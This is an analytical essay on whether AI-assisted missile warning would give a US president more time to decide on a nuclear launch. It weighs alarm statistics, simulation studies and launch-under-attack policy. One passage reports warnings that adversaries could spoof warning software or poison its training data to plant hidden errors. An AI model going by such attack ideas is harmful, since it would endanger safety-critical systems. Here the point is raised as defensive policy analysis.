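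The exponential distribution may exaggerate the benefit. It implies that an alarm that has puzzled officers for 15 minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as one that has just begun. But officers probably resolve the easy alarms first, so the ones that remain are harder. A program could halve the average time to resolve an alarm by handling the easy ones faster, without speeding up the dangerous ones. To reduce the risk of war, it would have to explain the rare alarms that last longest, and engineers have the fewest examples of those. It could also dismiss a real attack by mistake. The president would then lose the chance to launch under attack, but could still retaliate with submarines at sea.

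Barrett and colleagues estimate the average annual chance of a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia at 2 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. The average falls to 1 percent if leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, but alarms would be just as frequent and last just as long. In their analysis, this change reduced the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year.

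These percentages rely heavily on guesswork. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the model treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a leader who receives a serious one in a crisis, which averages to a one-in-two chance. The alarm counts date from 1977 to 1983, because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. The comparison between explaining alarms sooner and having longer to decide depends on the exponential distribution, but not on how likely a leader is to launch.

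### Can software recognize an attack it has never seen?

In the CSIS debate, Scharre argued that AI is too unreliable for NC3. Programs fail on events unlike those in their training data, and nobody has data from a nuclear war. A system might therefore work well for years in peacetime, so that its operators come to trust it, and then fail in a crisis. He pointed to the highly automated Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were nominally in control. He also warned that an adversary could spoof a program by feeding it deceptive signals, or tamper with its training data to plant errors that stay hidden until the adversary exploits them. An earlier warning might only add to the confusion if leaders didn't know whether to trust it.

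Mineiro conceded the point about data but defended a narrower use of AI than the one he attacked. Under her approach, people would still interpret the programs' results, and the software would be vetted as thoroughly as possible before any launch. She said nuclear command was the one area where she would never choose to accept risk, but she was more optimistic than Scharre that the Pentagon could adopt new technology and still meet that standard.

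Scharre's best answer to her call for testing was a comparison with self-driving cars. Developers improved the cars on the same roads where they would later operate, with accidents along the way, but nobody can rehearse a nuclear war like that. By the end, the two nearly agreed. Scharre thought it sensible for AI to identify and track a mobile missile launcher, but called using it to predict a surprise attack "a terrible application".

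The available test data support that distinction. If a program makes no errors in *n* trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. US Space Command tracked about 6,000 launches in 2025. A program that detected all of them would probably miss fewer than one in 2,000 launches of the same kinds, so a single year of data can provide strong evidence that software recognizes missiles.

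False alarms are harder to rule out. To show that it flags no more than one harmless event in a million, the rate a lone sensor would need in the earlier example, a program would have to assess about three million harmless events without an error. At the 6,500 events a month that the Space Force reported, that would take about 38 years. For surprise nuclear attacks, *n* is zero, so the formula sets no limit on the error rate.

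The words "of the same kinds" also matter. A rocket engine produces much the same plume in a test as in an attack, so Scharre's objection is weak for a single missile of a familiar type. It is stronger for a large attack, where the software might face hundreds of plumes, decoys, jamming, damaged satellites and nuclear explosions in the sensors' view. Hruby and Miller note that little real data exists on failures of the warning system itself, so engineers would have to simulate those too, and a simulation can prepare the software only for conditions its designers thought to include.

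Spoofing also threatens missile recognition. Hruby and Miller warn that an attacker could tamper with incoming data to hide a launch, or that a third country could send false signals of an attack as a diversion. Using two independent sensors is a good defense because an adversary would have to fool both in matching ways. But a fusion program that combines their data could give the adversary a single target.

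Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle how well warning software would cope with jamming, damaged sensors or a mass attack. There appears to be no published trial of it under these conditions. The Pentagon may also be slow to gain experience with such software. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" there to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

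The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing systems in conditions close to real use, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and with teams that simulate enemy attacks on the software. Confident errors are more dangerous because operators tend to defer to machines. The memo also warns that generative AI can present false content with confidence. That would be a serious problem in a program that summarized an attack for the president's advisers, but the warning doesn't apply to one that only sorts missile tracks.

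Judging intent is harder than recognizing a missile, because officers must combine the sensor data with facts from elsewhere. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a satellite alert of five American missiles. According to Scharre, Petrov reasoned that a surprise attack would involve far more than five, and he knew that the satellite system was new and might be faulty. He reported a malfunction. Scharre argued that an AI system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its training led it to do, without understanding the context or the stakes.

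The larger problem is proving that a program's judgment is reliable. Engineers could write a rule that treats five missiles as an unlikely first strike, and a current language model could draw the same inference from a description of the alert. But nobody can measure how often such inferences would be right, since there have been no real surprise nuclear attacks to compare with the false alarms. An adversary who knew the rule might also start with five missiles to make the attack look like a false alarm. Agahi, writing in November 2026, makes the same distinction as Scharre. She thinks AI may be effective at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat.

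Agahi's example of the danger comes from the US-Israeli war against Iran earlier in 2026, when the US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets much faster than before. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. She cites it as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. One strike can't show how often AI leads to such errors, and choosing targets is a different task from missile warning. But officers assessing an incoming attack can't delay it to check their assessment, whereas planners can usually postpone a strike while they check a target again.

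## Do the saved minutes reach the president and improve the decision?

A reliable assessment that is ready a minute early doesn't automatically give the president another minute to think, although premise 4 requires that it does. Warning officers, war planners, the Secret Service and missile-defense crews could use that minute instead, and a president who hears sooner may decide sooner. It is also unclear whether an extra minute would lead to a better choice. The most relevant surveys varied the options and the death tolls, not the time available to decide.

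### Who else could use the time

The officers who assess the attack can use the saved time before the president does. If the NORAD commander has a complete picture at minute 4 instead of minute 5, the commander can phone the radar sites again and still give the assessment at minute 5. The president then gets a more thoroughly checked warning but no more time than before.

STRATCOM's planners could use the time to prepare more strike options, a task Cotton hoped AI would help with. More options take longer to explain, so the briefing could use up the minute that the assessment saved. Extra options can also change what people choose. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. Each participant first chose between continuing the war and launching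 a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Later the researchers offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, people who had rejected a nuclear strike often switched to the smaller one because it looked better next to the larger.

A planner who adds a very large strike to the president's list of options could likewise make a smaller strike easier to accept. The effect might be weaker or stronger in a missile attack, because the survey participants were deciding how to end a conventional war.

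The Secret Service would want to move the president to safety. This would distract the president more than it would take time, because the president could still listen to a briefing in an elevator. Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, described playing the president in a virtual-reality simulation of an attack. He struggled to follow the details because one voice in his headset announced that evacuation helicopters were on the way while another was still explaining what the sensors had detected.

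### Golden Dome needs speed for its interceptors

Missile defense needs faster data most urgently. Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to include interceptors in orbit. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) explain in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that such an interceptor can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engines are burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit has brought it within range. In a large attack, there might be hundreds of missiles, each within reach of several interceptors. The system would have seconds to assign interceptors to missiles while ignoring decoys and debris.

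The program's leaders want to use AI to gain this kind of speed. On 14 September 2026, its manager, General Michael Guetlein, told an Air and Space Forces Association conference that command of the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would become more automated as a threat accelerated. Aviation Week summed up his view of AI that month in the headline *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The first large-scale tests had already concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to Lieutenant General Brian Gibson in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

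Guetlein wants to speed up decisions about firing interceptors, and deciding faster is nearly always better there because the target is getting away. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the program, complain that nobody has settled who decides that the threat has accelerated, or which shots the system may then take by itself. They recommend following Israel's civil-defense command, which can sound a warning within seconds of a radar detection because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them. A president who wants to deliberate during the attack can't settle everything beforehand this way.

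Interception need not reduce the president's time to decide, since a computer can send the same track to an interceptor and to NORAD simultaneously. But interception and attack assessment do compete for people. The NORAD commander also heads US Northern Command, which defends the country against missiles, so the same officer could be overseeing the interception while giving the attack assessment. Officers might also delay the final count of incoming warheads until they knew how many missiles the interceptors had destroyed. Successful interception would then lengthen characterization, though it would also make the result less frightening.

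### A faster verdict could bring a faster decision

On 27 February 2025, 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funding organizations met in Washington for a one-day unclassified workshop on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Federation of American Scientists organized it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI and paid for the event. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), one key aim participants discussed was to "enhance nuclear decision time" for the president. Some agreed that more time would be valuable, but participants also raised the possibility that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide more quickly, speed up the conflict and leave them with less time.

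The time leaders spend deciding is easily confused with the time they have available to decide. The introduction to the federation's summary lists "reduced decision time" among the assumptions behind the push for AI, while its findings describe the goal as enhancing decision time. The first phrase presumably refers to time spent and the second to time available. A system could reduce the time spent without anyone benefiting from an increase in the time available.

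A faster assessment could make the decision worse if it leads the president to decide before important evidence arrives. Suppose a president tends to decide four minutes after the briefing ends, and the first radar report arrives at minute 10. If the briefing ends at minute 7, the president decides at minute 11, knowing what the radar detected. If better software ends the briefing at minute 5, the president decides at minute 9, before the radar report arrives. The decision window is two minutes longer, but the president still deliberates for only four minutes and has less evidence.

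Calabria (2026) argues in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that AI will make decision-makers overconfident, especially in crises, and more willing to take risks. An officer who doubts the data will usually suggest waiting, but a polished display with a high confidence score might remove that doubt, so the officer no longer suggests it.

This is all expert opinion. The workshop participants didn't measure how quickly leaders decide with and without AI, and the summary doesn't record how many of the 30 shared the worry. The participants agreed that researchers should study how people react to different ways of presenting information, with and without AI analysis.

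### Could a rule reserve the time for the president?

Proponents can reply that the right procedure would prevent both problems. The duty general could start by telling the president the latest moment an order would still work, and a rule could forbid officers to press for an answer before then. Another rule could limit each office's speaking time and put evacuation instructions on a separate channel. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, recommend deliberate "friction" in nuclear procedures so that leaders have time for slow reasoning.

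The Federation of American Scientists mentions no public rule that reserves saved time for the president. As of June 2025, it knew of no agreed US guidance even on the broader question of where AI belongs in NC3. Under section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the closest provision it quotes, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. Congress was protecting human control, which a president could exercise in ten seconds, so the section does not guarantee time to decide. A classified procedure might contain a rule about time.

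In the Nuclear Threat Initiative article *Risky Business*, Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM, proposes requiring the president to consult cabinet members, military advisers and the National Security Council on decisions that are not urgent. The requirement would not apply during an incoming attack.

Any such rule could bind the officers on the call but not the president, who has sole authority and may give an order at once. It could also do harm if it reserved every saved minute for the president and left the warning centers none to look for a fault. It might work better to guarantee the president a minimum, such as five minutes after the briefing, and let officers use any time beyond that for further checks. The shortest attacks would not leave enough time to meet that minimum.

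### What fits into one, three or ten minutes

A president could use extra time to think, consult advisers, verify the warning or contact the adversary, but these take very different amounts of time. People ordinarily speak about 150 words a minute, so a minute is enough for a short question and an answer from someone already on the line. The table gives rough estimates of how long each takes, based on speaking speed and on how long officers took to resolve the alarms of 1978 to 1980.

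| Use of the time | 1 extra minute | 3 extra minutes | 10 extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Go back over one option | Compare three options | Consider objections and the option of waiting |
| Consult | One question to a person on the call | Brief advice from two or three people on the call | Find a missing adviser and hear a disagreement |
| Verify | Ask which sensors detected the attack | Have officers compare displays for an obvious fault | Complete a check like most of those in the records |
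| Contact the adversary | Too short | Place a call, with little time to talk | A short conversation, if the other leader answers |

Contacting the adversary is the hardest step to fit in. If aides took five minutes to reach the other leader and an interpreter repeated every sentence, the remaining five minutes would allow about 375 words between the two leaders. The answer might not help much either, since the other leader would probably deny an attack whether or not they had launched one. A call would be more useful if the other side could offer something officers could check, such as a research rocket's flight plan.

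Faster processing would probably save less than a minute in an ordinary ballistic-missile attack, so the first column applies. That would give the president time to ask one more good question.

The added minute also doesn't help verify the warning. Ending the briefing at minute 7 instead of minute 8 doesn't move the launch deadline, which is minute 27 on a 30-minute flight, and the sensors will have collected the same data by then either way. The president gains a minute to think and ask questions, but at the point when the evidence is weakest.

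Quick processing helps with data that arrive just before the deadline. If a radar report comes in 30 seconds before the deadline, a computer that takes 60 seconds to interpret it will finish too late, while one that takes five seconds leaves the president 25 seconds to consider the result. This is more likely to matter in a submarine attack, when radar confirmation may come close to the deadline.

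### Time pressure and the list of options

People make more mistakes when they hurry. In simple laboratory tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting, accuracy improves with more time to decide and then levels off. We can reasonably expect something similar of a president, but we can't tell from these tasks where the leveling off would begin in a nuclear crisis, or whether one more minute would make any difference.

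Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that stress and short deadlines lead to poor decisions because leaders fix on the first ideas they hear. He points to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early and later dropped them. This is good evidence for the value of time, but President Kennedy and his advisers argued for almost a week before he announced a naval blockade, so it supports giving leaders extra days rather than extra minutes. If Singer is right about first ideas, a briefing that ends sooner and rests on less evidence could do harm, because the president might fix on an early and mistaken account of the attack.

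Some errors of judgment may not depend much on time. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* discusses four errors that could affect nuclear deterrence, including overconfidence and the prominence effect, which is the tendency to decide based only on the consideration that seems most important. A president who is thinking only about saving the land-based missiles at minute 8 could still be thinking only about that at minute 20.

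The list of options can affect the decision even when the time available stays the same. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, found that people were less likely to launch when the list included an explicit choice not to, Scientific American reported. Those who switched had mostly picked the strike with the fewest casualties when the list contained only strikes. Weiner concluded that they had wanted to refuse but hadn't thought of it under pressure. Slovic and colleagues would therefore print "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes, in the same format, which would add a few seconds of reading.

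### A president's decision in virtual reality

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, also built a simulation of the decision, called *The Nuclear Biscuit* after the nickname for the card that carries the president's codes. A participant puts on a headset and sits at the president's desk until a siren sounds and an officer leads the way to an underground situation room. In Borger's session, a voice then reported that Russia had launched 299 missiles and said with high confidence that they were heading for the US mainland. It said the probable targets were missile silos in the northwest and that about 2 million Americans would die.

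A general told Borger that the United States would lose all its land-based missiles if he didn't decide before the clock ran out. His aide laid out three possible strikes, with estimates of 5 to 15 million, 10 to 25 million and 30 to 45 million Russian dead. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic for the first part of the session. Borger asked whether hackers could have caused the warning, and his aides said they couldn't be sure. A participant who tried to phone Vladimir Putin would have learned he was unavailable.

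Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Their summary for a seminar there describes one experiment and two controlled observations. They concluded that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would respond to an incoming strike.

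Few numbers have been published. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three strikes and that very few had decided not to respond. The podcast host Riles says in *Inside the Nuclear Decision* that two-thirds launched, even when they had heard that the warning might be false, but she does not say how many people took part. She also says they decided in seven or eight minutes, whereas Borger had 15. She may have been timing a shorter part of the session, or Weiner and Kütt may have used more than one version.

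Comparing the two figures is not a sound test of time pressure, because they may describe the same people. The two-thirds figure also cannot show that haste caused the launches, because the aide in Borger's session offered three options for striking and none for holding back. Weiner's later survey suggests that this alone makes people more likely to launch.

The participants also knew that nobody would die, and most had presumably never prepared for the role. Real presidents may not be much better prepared, since the researchers found no evidence that any except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills.

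The simulation had a political purpose as well as a scientific one. The campaign group Global Zero helped design and fund it, and Weiner said in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* that she hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of US nuclear policy. She and Kütt later demonstrated it to more than 30 senior congressional staff members, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. Those staff members shouldn't be counted as study participants.

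Borger's own session is more informative about time than the totals are. At the beginning he was short of quiet and advice. The siren made the first part of the briefing hard to follow, and he needed a few minutes to remember that a president could order it turned off. When the general then pointed out the clock, it stood at 12 minutes and 44 seconds, so if it had started at 15, more than two minutes had already gone. Borger eventually rejected all three strikes and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons only if the missiles landed and proved real. In the last few minutes he had time he couldn't use, because he froze and couldn't think of anything else to do. Weiner said some participants seemed to pick an option just to get the experience over with.

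### Would more minutes change the choice?

None of these findings shows what an extra minute would do. The surveys in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* varied how many people would die and which options were available, and participants answered after reading a mock news article. The public descriptions of *The Nuclear Biscuit* don't mention a group that had more time to decide.

A direct test would randomly assign people to sessions that were identical except for the time available. Some sessions should be false alarms, because launching on a false alarm is plainly a mistake. People disagree about whether a president should launch under a real attack, so a lower launch rate in those sessions wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions.

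The test would need many participants. If two-thirds of people launch with the shorter clock, researchers would need about 370 in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points in that share. For a drop of five points, they would need about 1,440 in each. One extra minute in 15 might well have an effect that small, and running nearly 3,000 people through a headset simulation one at a time would be slow and expensive. Recruiting them for an online version would be easy, but it would lose much of the stress.

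Researchers could answer a narrower question more easily with existing data. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did in the simulation, and of interviews afterwards, in a research archive, with release set for December 2025. If the transcripts include times, researchers could count how many participants made their final choice with minutes left. More time would probably have made little difference to those participants, because they didn't use all the time they had.

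## Is the launch deadline fixed?

The launch deadline could be moved, contrary to Premise 5, because physics fixes only the moment of impact. The deadline comes before impact because the United States wants to be able to fire its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, and because the president may not survive to give an order later. A change of policy could remove the first reason, and better command posts and communications could weaken the second. If neither reason applied, the president would have hours or days to decide. Faster processing, by comparison, would probably save less than a minute in an ordinary ballistic-missile attack.

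### Why there is a deadline

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos on the Great Plains. Chambers and colleagues explain that these missiles create more time pressure than other nuclear weapons because the warning system can detect an attack on them, nobody can move them to safety, and crews can launch them within minutes. Bombers can fly away from a threatened base if the warning comes early enough. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find and can take evasive action, so the president loses little by waiting a day to order them to fire.

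The pressure also depends on the size of the attack. If only a few silos were under threat, hundreds of other missiles would remain and the president would have little reason to hurry. Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. They call such an attack extremely unlikely.

The second reason for a deadline is that the attack might kill the president or cut communications with the forces. Chambers and colleagues worry most about a cruise missile or hypersonic glider aimed at the leadership in Washington. The president then has to decide before whichever deadline comes first.

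Suppose intercontinental missiles reach the silos at minute 30, and an order to launch the Minutemen takes three minutes to transmit and execute. Suppose also that in some attacks a submarine-launched missile hits Washington at minute 12, and that the president needs one minute to get an order out.

| Attack | Does the president want to launch before impact? | Can someone still give orders after Washington is hit? | Deadline |
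|---|---|---|---|
| Silos only | Yes | Not needed | Minute 27 |
| Silos only | No | Not needed | None for hours |
| Silos and Washington | Yes | No | Minute 11 |
| Silos and Washington | No | No | Minute 11 |
| Silos and Washington | No | Yes | None for hours |

If nobody could give orders after Washington was hit, giving up the option of launching the Minuteman missiles early would gain no time to decide. Critics who say the president would have hours are therefore assuming that the command system would survive.

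The United States has backups for ordering a launch after an attack. Knight-Boyle writes that one of the Air Force's E-4B command aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can relay a launch order to submarines and bombers, and can launch Minuteman missiles itself if the underground control centers are disabled. If the president dies, a successor can give the order. The remaining time pressure depends on how much the president trusts these backups.

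### Policy since the 1970s

Falcone and colleagues date the launch-under-attack posture to 1979, when officials feared that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy the Minuteman missiles in a surprise attack. In July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59. He kept a policy of not relying on launch on warning, but ordered planners to give the president that option, especially for the vulnerable land-based missiles. The following year, the Reagan White House declared in its *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy* that after a nuclear attack the United States and its allies "must prevail".

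Later administrations kept both parts of Carter's policy. In the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Obama administration promised to strengthen the command system to "maximize Presidential decision time in a nuclear crisis". It also planned to explore new ways of basing land-based missiles that would reduce the incentive to launch them promptly, but it kept nearly all of them on alert.

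President Obama went further in 2013, telling the Pentagon to "examine and reduce the role of launch under attack in contingency planning" because the chance of a surprise disarming attack had become "exceedingly remote", according to the White House fact sheet reproduced by MilitarySpot. The military would still keep the ability to launch under attack. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed this view of the threat as important but late in *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later* was skeptical, calling the order "supposedly justified" by the low chance of such an attack.

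The Biden administration stated the policy most plainly, writing in its 2022 review that the United States could launch during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response", because its forces could withstand a first strike.

No public statement from 2025 or 2026 appears to change this. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that there would be no formal posture review and praised the declaratory policy of President Trump's first term, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The Pentagon is conducting a less formal strategy review. Colby and Admiral Correll focused on limited nuclear options for regional wars when they previewed it in August, the magazine reported in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Colby also said that a regional nuclear war was a greater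 danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). Much the same judgment of the threat led Obama to reduce the role of launch under attack, but Colby has not publicly drawn that conclusion.

Keeping the option, even without relying on it, means that STRATCOM still has to be ready to launch within minutes and someone still has to tell the president when the chance will expire. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the analyst Tom Collina argue that this pressure could force a president into "a dangerous corner". In their book *The Button*, which Knight-Boyle discusses, they say retaliation does not have to be immediate to deter an attack, so the president can wait.

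They argue that the choice to keep the option of firing the Minutemen before impact is what limits decision time. Chambers and colleagues disagree with them about policy but largely concede the point about time, writing that in a large-scale attack, "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes", since the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They conclude that the need for decision time should not be the main reason for improving warning sensors, and that reducing false alarms could take priority.

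The House first wanted a study of reducing the role of launch under attack. After a compromise with the Senate, Congress passed a law that asked instead for ways to increase the president's decision time.

### What would survive an attack

The case for waiting is stronger if many missiles would survive. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. They don't give the assumptions behind the simulations, though the result depends heavily on them.

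If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead independently has a chance *p* of destroying its target, then:

**surviving missiles = 400 × (1 − p)²**

| Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Missiles that survive two warheads per silo |
|---|---|
| 30% | 196 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 70% | 36 |
| 90% | 4 |

For about 200 missiles to survive, each attacking warhead would need a roughly 70 percent chance of failing, or the attacker would have to send fewer warheads. Unreliable missiles, poor accuracy and interference between nearby explosions could all contribute to such a failure rate, but a president should not count on it. The submarines give a president a stronger reason to wait. If eight were at sea, each with 20 missiles carrying four warheads, they would have 640 warheads even if the attack destroyed every Minuteman.

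Falcone and colleagues also cite an analysis claiming that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian strike than before it. The ratio could rise because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos, leaving little reason to hit them. For example, if the United States starts with 1,040 warheads, 640 on submarines at sea and one on each of 400 Minutemen, and has 800 targets, it has 1.3 warheads per target. If 36 Minutemen survive and Russia has emptied 300 silos, 676 warheads remain for 500 targets, or about 1.35 each. If no Minutemen survive, the ratio is 1.28. In both cases, the United States loses more than a third of its warheads but can cover the remaining targets about as well as before.

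The result depends on how many silos Russia empties. An attack using fewer missiles with more warheads on each would leave more targets and lower the ratio. Even then, hundreds of warheads at sea could do enormous damage to Russia, which critics of prompt launch consider enough to deter an attack.

### Deciding now and launching later

In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone and colleagues want to replace launch under attack with "decide under attack", an idea from Admiral James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike by all or part of the nuclear force, and might, for example, ready the submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid escalation. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president or cut communications, the forces would carry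 out the order.

The delay would last until better evidence arrived, such as a report from another sensor or confirmation that a weapon had exploded. The authors say this would expand "the decision space", a phrase officials also use for the benefits of AI, but here the gain comes from a change of policy. In their fictional vignette, the new rule also helps the warning operator, who can report an alert at once and keep checking it without fearing that a correction would come too late.

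The delayed order would preserve the president's control over retaliation, so it addresses the fear that the president could die before giving an order. It would not protect the Minuteman missiles, and any that had not launched when the warheads arrived would have to survive the attack.

A delayed launch order also changes what happens when communications fail. Forces now launch only if they receive an order, but after a delayed order they would launch unless they received a cancellation. Suppose that a president facing a convincing false alarm has a 10 percent chance of ordering an immediate launch, but a 50 percent chance of ordering a delayed one because it seems safer. If cancellation fails 1 percent of the time, the chance of a mistaken strike is 0.5 percent, one-twentieth of the chance under the immediate-launch policy. If cancellation fails 20 percent of the time, the chance is 10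 percent under either policy.

Falcone and colleagues recognize the worst case, in which an adversary sends a convincing false signal to several warning systems and then disrupts communications. They argue that other communication links would still work, since no real attack would have destroyed them, and that the delay would leave time to use them. This is reasonable for an isolated fault, but an adversary skilled enough to fool several sensors might also have prepared to disrupt the backup links, so the sensor and communication failures would not be independent.

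American presidents have tried a more extreme version of this idea. Knight-Boyle describes standing orders, code-named "Furtherance", in force from 1957 to 1968. They included a full nuclear response against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended major changes, and he removed the automatic response. A delayed order would be much safer, because the president would give it in response to a particular warning and could withdraw it, but it would bring back some of the danger Johnson's advisers wanted to remove.

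A simpler rule would be to give no order until sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil. A communications failure during a false alarm could not then cause a launch. But the United States would not retaliate if the attack killed the president and every successor, or cut them all off from the nuclear forces. A president confident in the backup command posts should prefer this rule, but one who isn't has a reason to want the delayed order.

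### Other ways to gain time

Above all, Chambers and colleagues wanted better preparation. They interviewed 33 specialists, held a workshop and ran two tabletop exercises, and found that most senior advisers had little experience of how a nuclear decision would work. The military had already made its conference scripts more conversational and trained the president's aides to help. The study team recommended further exercises and a crisis handbook setting out what information and consultations each kind of decision would need. These measures would cost little. In the earlier example, halving the length of the conference and briefing saved between 1.5 and 4 minutes. But a well-rehearsed call could become a routine in which nobody asks awkward questions.

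They also recommended better intelligence about preparations for an attack. An adversary might move its forces or send unusual orders hours or days before launching, and officials could begin preparing options then. Analysts watched closely for such signs during the Cold War, but that effort has since declined. Misreading the signs is a real risk, though a mistake would do less harm if the warning led only to planning.

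Minutemen taken off alert could not be launched within minutes, so a president could not fire them on a false alarm. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems were designed to run continuously and often fail to restart after maintenance. He also feared that if both countries took missiles off alert, they would race to restore them in a crisis, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. The restart problem would not apply to a new missile designed to be switched off and on. The danger of a race would remain, but it would be smaller if each side had enough submarines at sea to retaliate without its silo missiles.

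Weaver preferred sending more submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert as a crisis grew. The president would then have more weapons that could survive an attack and less need to launch the Minutemen. Knight-Boyle points out that an adversary might see these steps as preparation for an attack. They would also come too late in a surprise attack, when the pressure is greatest.

Removing the Minutemen would eliminate their deadline and save a great deal of money. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that their replacement, the Sentinel missile, would cost about $141 billion. But an attacker would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy the silos. Without them, the main targets would be a handful of submarine ports, bomber bases and command posts, and the United States would depend much more on its submarines staying hidden.

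| Measure | Time gained | Cost | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster sensor processing | Usually under a minute | New software and testing | Officers trust a wrong result |
| Shorter, rehearsed briefings | About 1.5 to 4 min | Low | Fewer questions |
| Earlier intelligence warning | Hours or days, if there are signs | More analysts and collection | Misread preparations |
| Survivable command and communications | Hours, if the president is also willing to wait | Billions of dollars | False confidence in the backups |
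| Waiting for confirmed explosions | Hours, if command survives | Low | Loss of many silo missiles |
| Delayed order | Until the delay ends | New procedures and probably equipment | A cancellation that doesn't arrive |
| Missiles off alert | Hours, if command survives | Moderate | A race to restore them |
| No silo missiles | Hours, if command survives | Large savings | Dependence on submarines |

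Waiting for confirmed explosions gives leaders the most time for the least money, but only if command posts and communications can survive an attack. Such systems are expensive. In 2024 the Air Force awarded a contract worth about $13 billion for aircraft to replace its E-4B airborne command posts. The United States is already paying for much of this work, so a policy of waiting might add little cost.

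### Why defenders want to keep prompt launch

Chambers and colleagues considered giving up prompt launch and advised against it. Their first reason is that prompt launch helps deter an attack, partly through the time pressure that worries critics. If Russia were sure it could destroy the Minuteman missiles on the ground, it might be more optimistic about a first strike. The chance that the missiles would already have been launched makes the result harder to predict. Russian leaders would also have to consider that an American president with only minutes to think might respond with hundreds of weapons.

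This argument is weaker because, according to the same study, Russia almost certainly couldn't destroy a large part of the American force without a dramatic improvement in finding submarines. Prompt launch therefore adds to a deterrent that is already strong. It would matter more if such an improvement came, or if Russia believed in the middle of a long war that nuclear escalation was inevitable and that striking first would help. The United States could keep much of the benefit by retaining the ability to launch promptly without planning to use it, since Russia could never be sure what a president would do. But Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having the option puts pressure on the president. If they are right, retaining the option to deter Russia would also keep the deadline in place.

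The second reason is damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's remaining weapons before it can use them. After a first strike had killed millions of Americans, a president might want to prevent another. Speed matters here, but launching under attack saves less time than one might expect. Minuteman missiles fired at minute 27 would reach Russia at about minute 57, so Russia would have had nearly an hour since its first launch to fire or move its remaining missiles. If a president waited for explosions at minute 30 and ordered submarines to fire five minutes later, the order would take 12 to 15 minutes to carry out, so the submarines' missiles would leave about 20 minutes later than the Minutemen would have. That delay could lead to many deaths if Russia was about to fire again, but it would make no difference if Russia had already fired or hidden its remaining missiles.

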